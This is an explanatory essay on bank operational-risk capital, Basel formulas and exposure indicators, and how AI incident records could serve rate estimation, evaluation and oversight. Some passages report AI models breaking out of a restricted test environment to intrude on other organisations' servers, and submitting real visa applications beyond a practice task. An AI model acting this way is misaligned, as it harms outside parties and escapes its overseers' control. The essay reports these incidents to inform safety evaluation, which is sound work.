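### Why a few large losses governed the answer

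Suppose a bank has ten losses of €20,000 or more in one category each year. It would have 10,000 such losses in 1,000 years, so to estimate the size of a once-in-1,000-years loss, it needs to know what amount only one loss in 10,000 exceeds. After ten years, it has only 100 losses from which to estimate that amount.

The bank has to extrapolate, and the result depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. In the table, the number of losses above a given size falls by the same factor each time that size rises tenfold. The Boston Fed researchers made the same assumption when they corrected public loss data.

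| Fraction of losses remaining at ten times the size | Expected losses over €200,000 in ten years | Loss exceeded once in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 32 | 3 | €9 million |
| 1 in 18 | 6 | €32 million |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | €200 million |

Seven more losses over €200,000 in a decade raise the estimate more than twentyfold. With only 100 losses, a bank whose data best matched the middle row could barely rule out the other two. The choice of curve also matters, because two curves can fit the same 100 losses about equally well but give very different figures for much larger losses.

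Nobody could properly check the banks' estimates either. If 100 banks compared their estimates with ten years of results, they would expect one breach in total. If breaches were independent, the chance of seeing none would be 37% when the estimates were right and 14% when breaches were twice as likely as estimated.

### The formula that replaced the models

In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to replace the models and the simpler methods with one formula. Its stated aim was to balance simplicity, comparability and sensitivity to risk, according to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*. The models were complex and hard to compare, since two banks with similar losses could reach different capital figures by choosing different curves. The Committee removed the models from its rules in December 2017, according to its *Definitions and application*.

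The new formula starts with a charge based on the bank's size, called the business indicator component (BIC). This charge is calculated from the business indicator, which comes from the bank's financial statements. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* sets the BIC at 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of the rest. For a bank with an indicator of €35 billion, the BIC is €5.37 billion.

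The bank then multiplies the BIC by its loss multiplier:

loss multiplier = ln(*e* − 1 + (LC / BIC)^0.8)

LC, the loss component, is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the previous ten years. The number *e* is about 2.718, and ln is the natural logarithm. For the bank in the example:

| Average annual losses | LC / BIC | Loss multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.54 | €2.9 billion |
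| €179 million | 0.5 | 0.83 | €4.5 billion |
| €358 million | 1 | 1.00 | €5.4 billion |
| €716 million | 2 | 1.24 | €6.7 billion |
| €3.58 billion | 10 | 2.08 | €11.2 billion |

Capital rises less than proportionally with past losses. Multiplying the losses in the third row by ten only about doubles the capital. If the bank in that row had one extra loss of €1 billion, its ten-year average would rise by €100 million and its capital by about €410 million. In a model, the same loss could have changed the estimated shape of the whole tail of the loss distribution.

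### Which countries still count past losses

National supervisors can fix the multiplier at 1, which takes past losses out of the formula. ORX's tracker shows which have done so, although some entries are older than others.

| Jurisdiction | Past losses in the formula? | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | No | January 2023 |
| Canada | Yes | February 2023 |
| Singapore | Yes | July 2024 |
| European Union | No | January 2025 |
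| Switzerland | Yes | January 2025 |
| South Africa | Yes | July 2025 |
| United Kingdom | No | January 2027 |
| India | Yes | Not confirmed |

ORX still lists South Africa's use of losses as under consultation, but according to BLSA's *Revised operational risk framework (Basel III)* (2025), the country's new framework includes historical losses.

ORX summarises several reasons the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority gave for fixing the multiplier. Very large losses are rare and differ so much that one seldom helps predict the next. Old losses also become less informative as a bank's business changes, yet the formula gives a loss from nine years ago the same weight as one from last year. And because capital under the formula rises more slowly than losses, the regulator preferred to use its own, more flexible assessments for banks with very large losses.

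The United States still uses its version of the models for its largest banks. In March 2026, its regulators proposed replacing them with a charge that reflects a bank's business volume, adjusted for activities such as investment management that have had lower operational risk (Federal Reserve, 2026). An earlier plan from September 2024 would have stopped adjusting the charge for past losses but still required banks to record descriptions of losses over $20,000, according to ORX. The Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision expects a final vote in December 2026, according to Schroeder (2026) in *Bowman*.

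The effect on capital depends on the starting point. Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies' Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026) reproduces the regulators' estimates for nine large bank holding companies. Their risk-weighted assets for operational risk would fall from $1,745 billion under the models to $927 billion. But the models often don't determine how much capital is needed, because the companies must also meet a separate standardised requirement. Once the regulators included stress tests and other planned changes, they estimated that core capital for operational risk would rise from $113 billion to $130 billion.

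The European Union has fixed the multiplier at 1 but still makes banks record and classify their losses. The Basel rules likewise don't exempt banks from publishing their loss data when the multiplier is fixed. Supervisors can still use the records to question a bank about its controls, and researchers can use them to study what makes losses more likely.

### Why a count is not a rate

Suppose a bank with two million accounts has 400 frauds in one year, and the next year it has three million accounts and 480 frauds. The count has risen by 20%, but the rate has fallen by 20%, from 2 frauds per 10,000 accounts to 1.6. The number of accounts is the exposure indicator.

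In its May 2001 survey, the Basel Committee asked banks for exposure indicators so that it could combine losses from different banks and relate past losses to a bank's current level of business. It asked all banks for figures from their financial statements, such as income, assets and number of accounts. It also encouraged them to report the number and value of their transactions, and let them suggest other indicators.

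For fraud in retail banking, the Committee's draft formulas used the number of accounts, with transactions as an alternative. The Committee planned to weigh how well each indicator measured what was at risk against how easily banks could collect it.

The choice of indicator can reverse a comparison of error rates. Suppose two banks each make 100 payment errors a year. Bank A processes 10 million payments and has €1 billion of income, while Bank B processes 20 million payments and has €500 million of income. Bank A's error rate is twice Bank B's per payment, but half Bank B's per euro of income. The number of payments is clearly the better indicator for payment errors, but a bank's income is much easier to look up.

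The Committee let banks estimate their number of transactions from sample days instead of counting every one. The banks had to choose the days without bias, and the sample had to cover at least half of the business.

### AI investment and losses at US banks

Researchers can also use exposure indicators to test whether AI makes operational losses more likely. In *AI and Operational Losses*, McLemore and Mihov (2025) studied 36 large US bank holding companies from 2010 to 2018. These companies held about 82% of the industry's assets at the end of 2018. They used 259,408 losses of at least $20,000 from confidential reports to the Federal Reserve, and divided each company's quarterly losses by its total assets.

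The reports use the seven Basel event types, which don't identify losses involving AI. McLemore and Mihov therefore measured AI investment by the share of each company's US employees who had AI skills, based mainly on their online résumés. They found that an increase of one standard deviation in this share was associated with 24% higher operational losses, or $12 million a quarter for the median company, which had assets of about $174 billion. Very large losses were also 22% to 30% more common.

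The extra losses were in external fraud; clients, products and business practices; and system failures. The evidence was weakest for system failures. McLemore and Mihov had also expected more losses from execution, delivery and process management, because automated systems can repeat an error quickly. They found no clear link.

A correlation like this could arise because banks with high losses hire AI specialists to reduce them. To address this, McLemore and Mihov used data on the universities where each company's science and engineering staff had studied. By 2010, some companies already employed many graduates of universities that were strong in AI research, which made it easier for them to recruit AI specialists when commercial demand for AI grew rapidly a few years later. The relationship between AI investment and higher losses held in this test. This is evidence that AI investment was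 a cause of the losses, provided the old university links affected losses only by making AI staff easier to hire.

The timing also supports a causal reading. Losses rose about a year after a company increased its share of AI staff, and there was no sign that they had been rising before. The rise in losses didn't last, which suggests that much of it came from the difficulty of introducing new systems. The link between AI staff and losses was weaker at companies with stronger risk management, but McLemore and Mihov had risk management data for only 17 companies and had to assume that the quality of risk management stayed the same after 2013.

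This is stronger evidence than a simple correlation, but it doesn't settle the question. The sample has only 36 companies, so a few unusual ones could influence the results. The share of AI staff is also an indirect measure, since a bank that buys its AI from a supplier may employ few specialists. Companies that recruit from leading research universities may differ in other ways that affect losses, although McLemore and Mihov controlled for many of these differences, including links to universities strong in other areas of computer science.

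Better records are another possible explanation that the university test can't rule out. AI specialists might help a bank detect frauds it would otherwise have missed, which would raise recorded losses even if actual losses didn't rise. Better detection is less likely to explain the rise in very large losses, which are hard to overlook.

The data also end four years before ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about chatbots or AI agents. A repeat of the study would be more informative if banks had flagged the losses that involved AI.

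McLemore and Mihov also tested whether past losses predict future ones, which the UK regulator doubted. Companies with higher past losses tended to have higher current losses, but the relationship wasn't statistically significant in every version of the test.

### Finding a denominator for AI

An AI incident database normally has counts but no exposure indicator. If AI use doubles in a year and incidents rise by 50%, the database shows a worsening problem even though incidents per use have fallen by a quarter.

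The best denominator for an incident rate depends on the type of harm. For self-driving cars it might be miles driven, and for a hiring tool the number of applicants it assesses. For an AI agent, tasks are easy to count, but one may take a minute and another a week. Hours of operation or actions taken outside the company's own systems might be better.

When Anthropic searched for intrusions by its models, the incident rate depended heavily on the choice of denominator. The first review found one incident for every 47,000 cybersecurity test runs. The wider search found one for every 120 million transcripts, or one for every 2.3 million that showed signs of internet access. The last rate is probably more useful than the rate for all transcripts, because a model without internet access could hardly have broken into another organisation. None of these rates applies to ordinary customers, who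 rarely ask a model to practise hacking.

Judging safeguards also requires denominators. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that incident reports could show whether models without certain safeguards are involved in harm disproportionately often. Suppose 60% of incidents involve models without a particular safeguard. If those models account for 60% of use, there is no sign that the safeguard helps, but if they account for 20% of use, their incident rate is six times that of the other models.

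Developers have most of this information but may regard it as commercially sensitive. A regulator could ask for it in confidence and publish only rates or broad ranges of usage. It could also accept estimates from sample days, as the Basel Committee did.

### Using incidents in evaluation

An evaluation tests an AI system under controlled conditions, often before release. Incidents can suggest tests that nobody had thought of. For example, after Anthropic's model submitted real visa applications because a practice form didn't load, an evaluator could give other models a broken practice form and see whether they stop, ask for help or look for the real form. One well-described incident is enough to design such a test, so no exposure indicator is needed.

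An incident description has to include more than the harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes looking at the system itself, such as its training data, at its surroundings, such as the tools it could use, and at errors such as misinterpreting a request. Sidhu and colleagues describe 2024 work by Mylius that used language models to suggest possible causes from incident reports and arrange them in a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of faults that could have produced it. These causes are only candidates, but an evaluator can test each one.

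Real incidents can also reveal weaknesses in existing tests and safeguards. Anthropic, for example, has used its known incidents to check new monitors. A 2025 study by Rao and colleagues, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, compared the risks developers expected with the harms that occurred. Harms that developers seldom mention but that often appear in incident records are good candidates for new tests.

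Checking whether a safety test predicts failures is harder, because it requires usage figures for every system tested. Suppose 50 AI systems pass a test and 50 fail it. If the systems that failed go on to have 20 incidents per million uses and those that passed have two, the test seems to predict incidents. If the figures are six and five, the test predicts little. The comparison could still mislead if developers kept the systems that failed away from risky work.

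Incident records can also reveal failures too rare to appear in a test. If a system completes 1,000 test runs without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At a million uses a day, that would mean up to about 3,000 failures a day. However, it is better to find potentially fatal failures in testing.

### Using incidents in oversight

A regulator can act on a single incident without knowing how common such incidents are. The Hugging Face breach led to a state investigation and questions from California's legislators. It also seems to have prompted Anthropic to review its own tests.

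Counts are also useful for deciding where to look first. If a regulator receives 40 complaints about one hiring tool and two about each of its competitors, it has a good reason to inspect that tool. The tool may have 20 times as many users, which the inspector can check. The count alone would be a weaker reason to fine the developer.

A regulator could cautiously follow the structure of the Basel formula when dividing regular inspections among developers. It could base each developer's share on the scale of its business, then make a small adjustment for past incidents. A developer with no recorded incidents would still have some inspections, just as a bank with no losses must still hold capital equal to 54% of its size-based charge. A large adjustment would give developers a strong reason to report fewer incidents.

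Some trends may also be predictable. Forecasting is established in fields such as aviation and epidemiology, according to Sidhu and colleagues, but work on AI incidents has mostly focused on causes and general patterns. Frequent events such as AI-assisted scams are the most promising to forecast, since a regulator can compare each month's forecast with what happened and improve the next one.

### Ranking developers

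Incident records can't yet support a fair ranking of AI developers. Even if two developers report their incidents honestly, the one that searches its records much more thoroughly may report more incidents and so look less safe.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents found | 60 | 20 |
| Conversations | 10 billion | 1 billion |
| Incidents found per billion conversations | 6 | 20 |
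| Share of its incidents that the developer finds | 20% | 80% |
| Estimated incidents per billion conversations | 30 | 25 |

Developer A looks worse by the count, better by the rate, and worse again after allowing for missed incidents. Nobody knows the figures in the fourth row, though independent searches could help to estimate them. Even perfectly measured rates would partly reflect how people use the systems if, for example, A mostly serves schoolchildren and B mostly serves hospitals.

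One developer's figures over time are easier to interpret, provided its monitoring and customers haven't changed much. Rates for similar products used for the same task, such as two tools that write medical notes, would also be easier to compare than company totals.

### Estimating catastrophic risk

The banks' experience is a strong warning against using incident records to calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Banks could measure every loss in money and had pools of many thousands of past losses, but small changes in the data or the curve fitted to them still produced very different estimates. AI incident databases have no common unit of harm, and the systems they cover change within months.

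The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence of safety. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 26% a year, ten years would pass without one about 5% of the time. If the risk is growing because systems are becoming more capable, the early years of the record are even weaker evidence about the next year.

Ordinary incidents may also have little in common with a catastrophe. A thousand chatbot errors can show how often chatbots give bad advice, but not how likely an AI agent is to disable a power grid. The UK regulator argued similarly that one rare disaster in banking seldom predicts another.

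An incident can still show that one step towards a catastrophe is possible. The Hugging Face breach proved that a restricted test environment can fail to keep AI agents away from other companies' servers. A risk analyst who had assumed before July 2026 that this wouldn't happen could no longer put its chance at zero, though the breach didn't show how often it would happen or how likely the remaining steps were.
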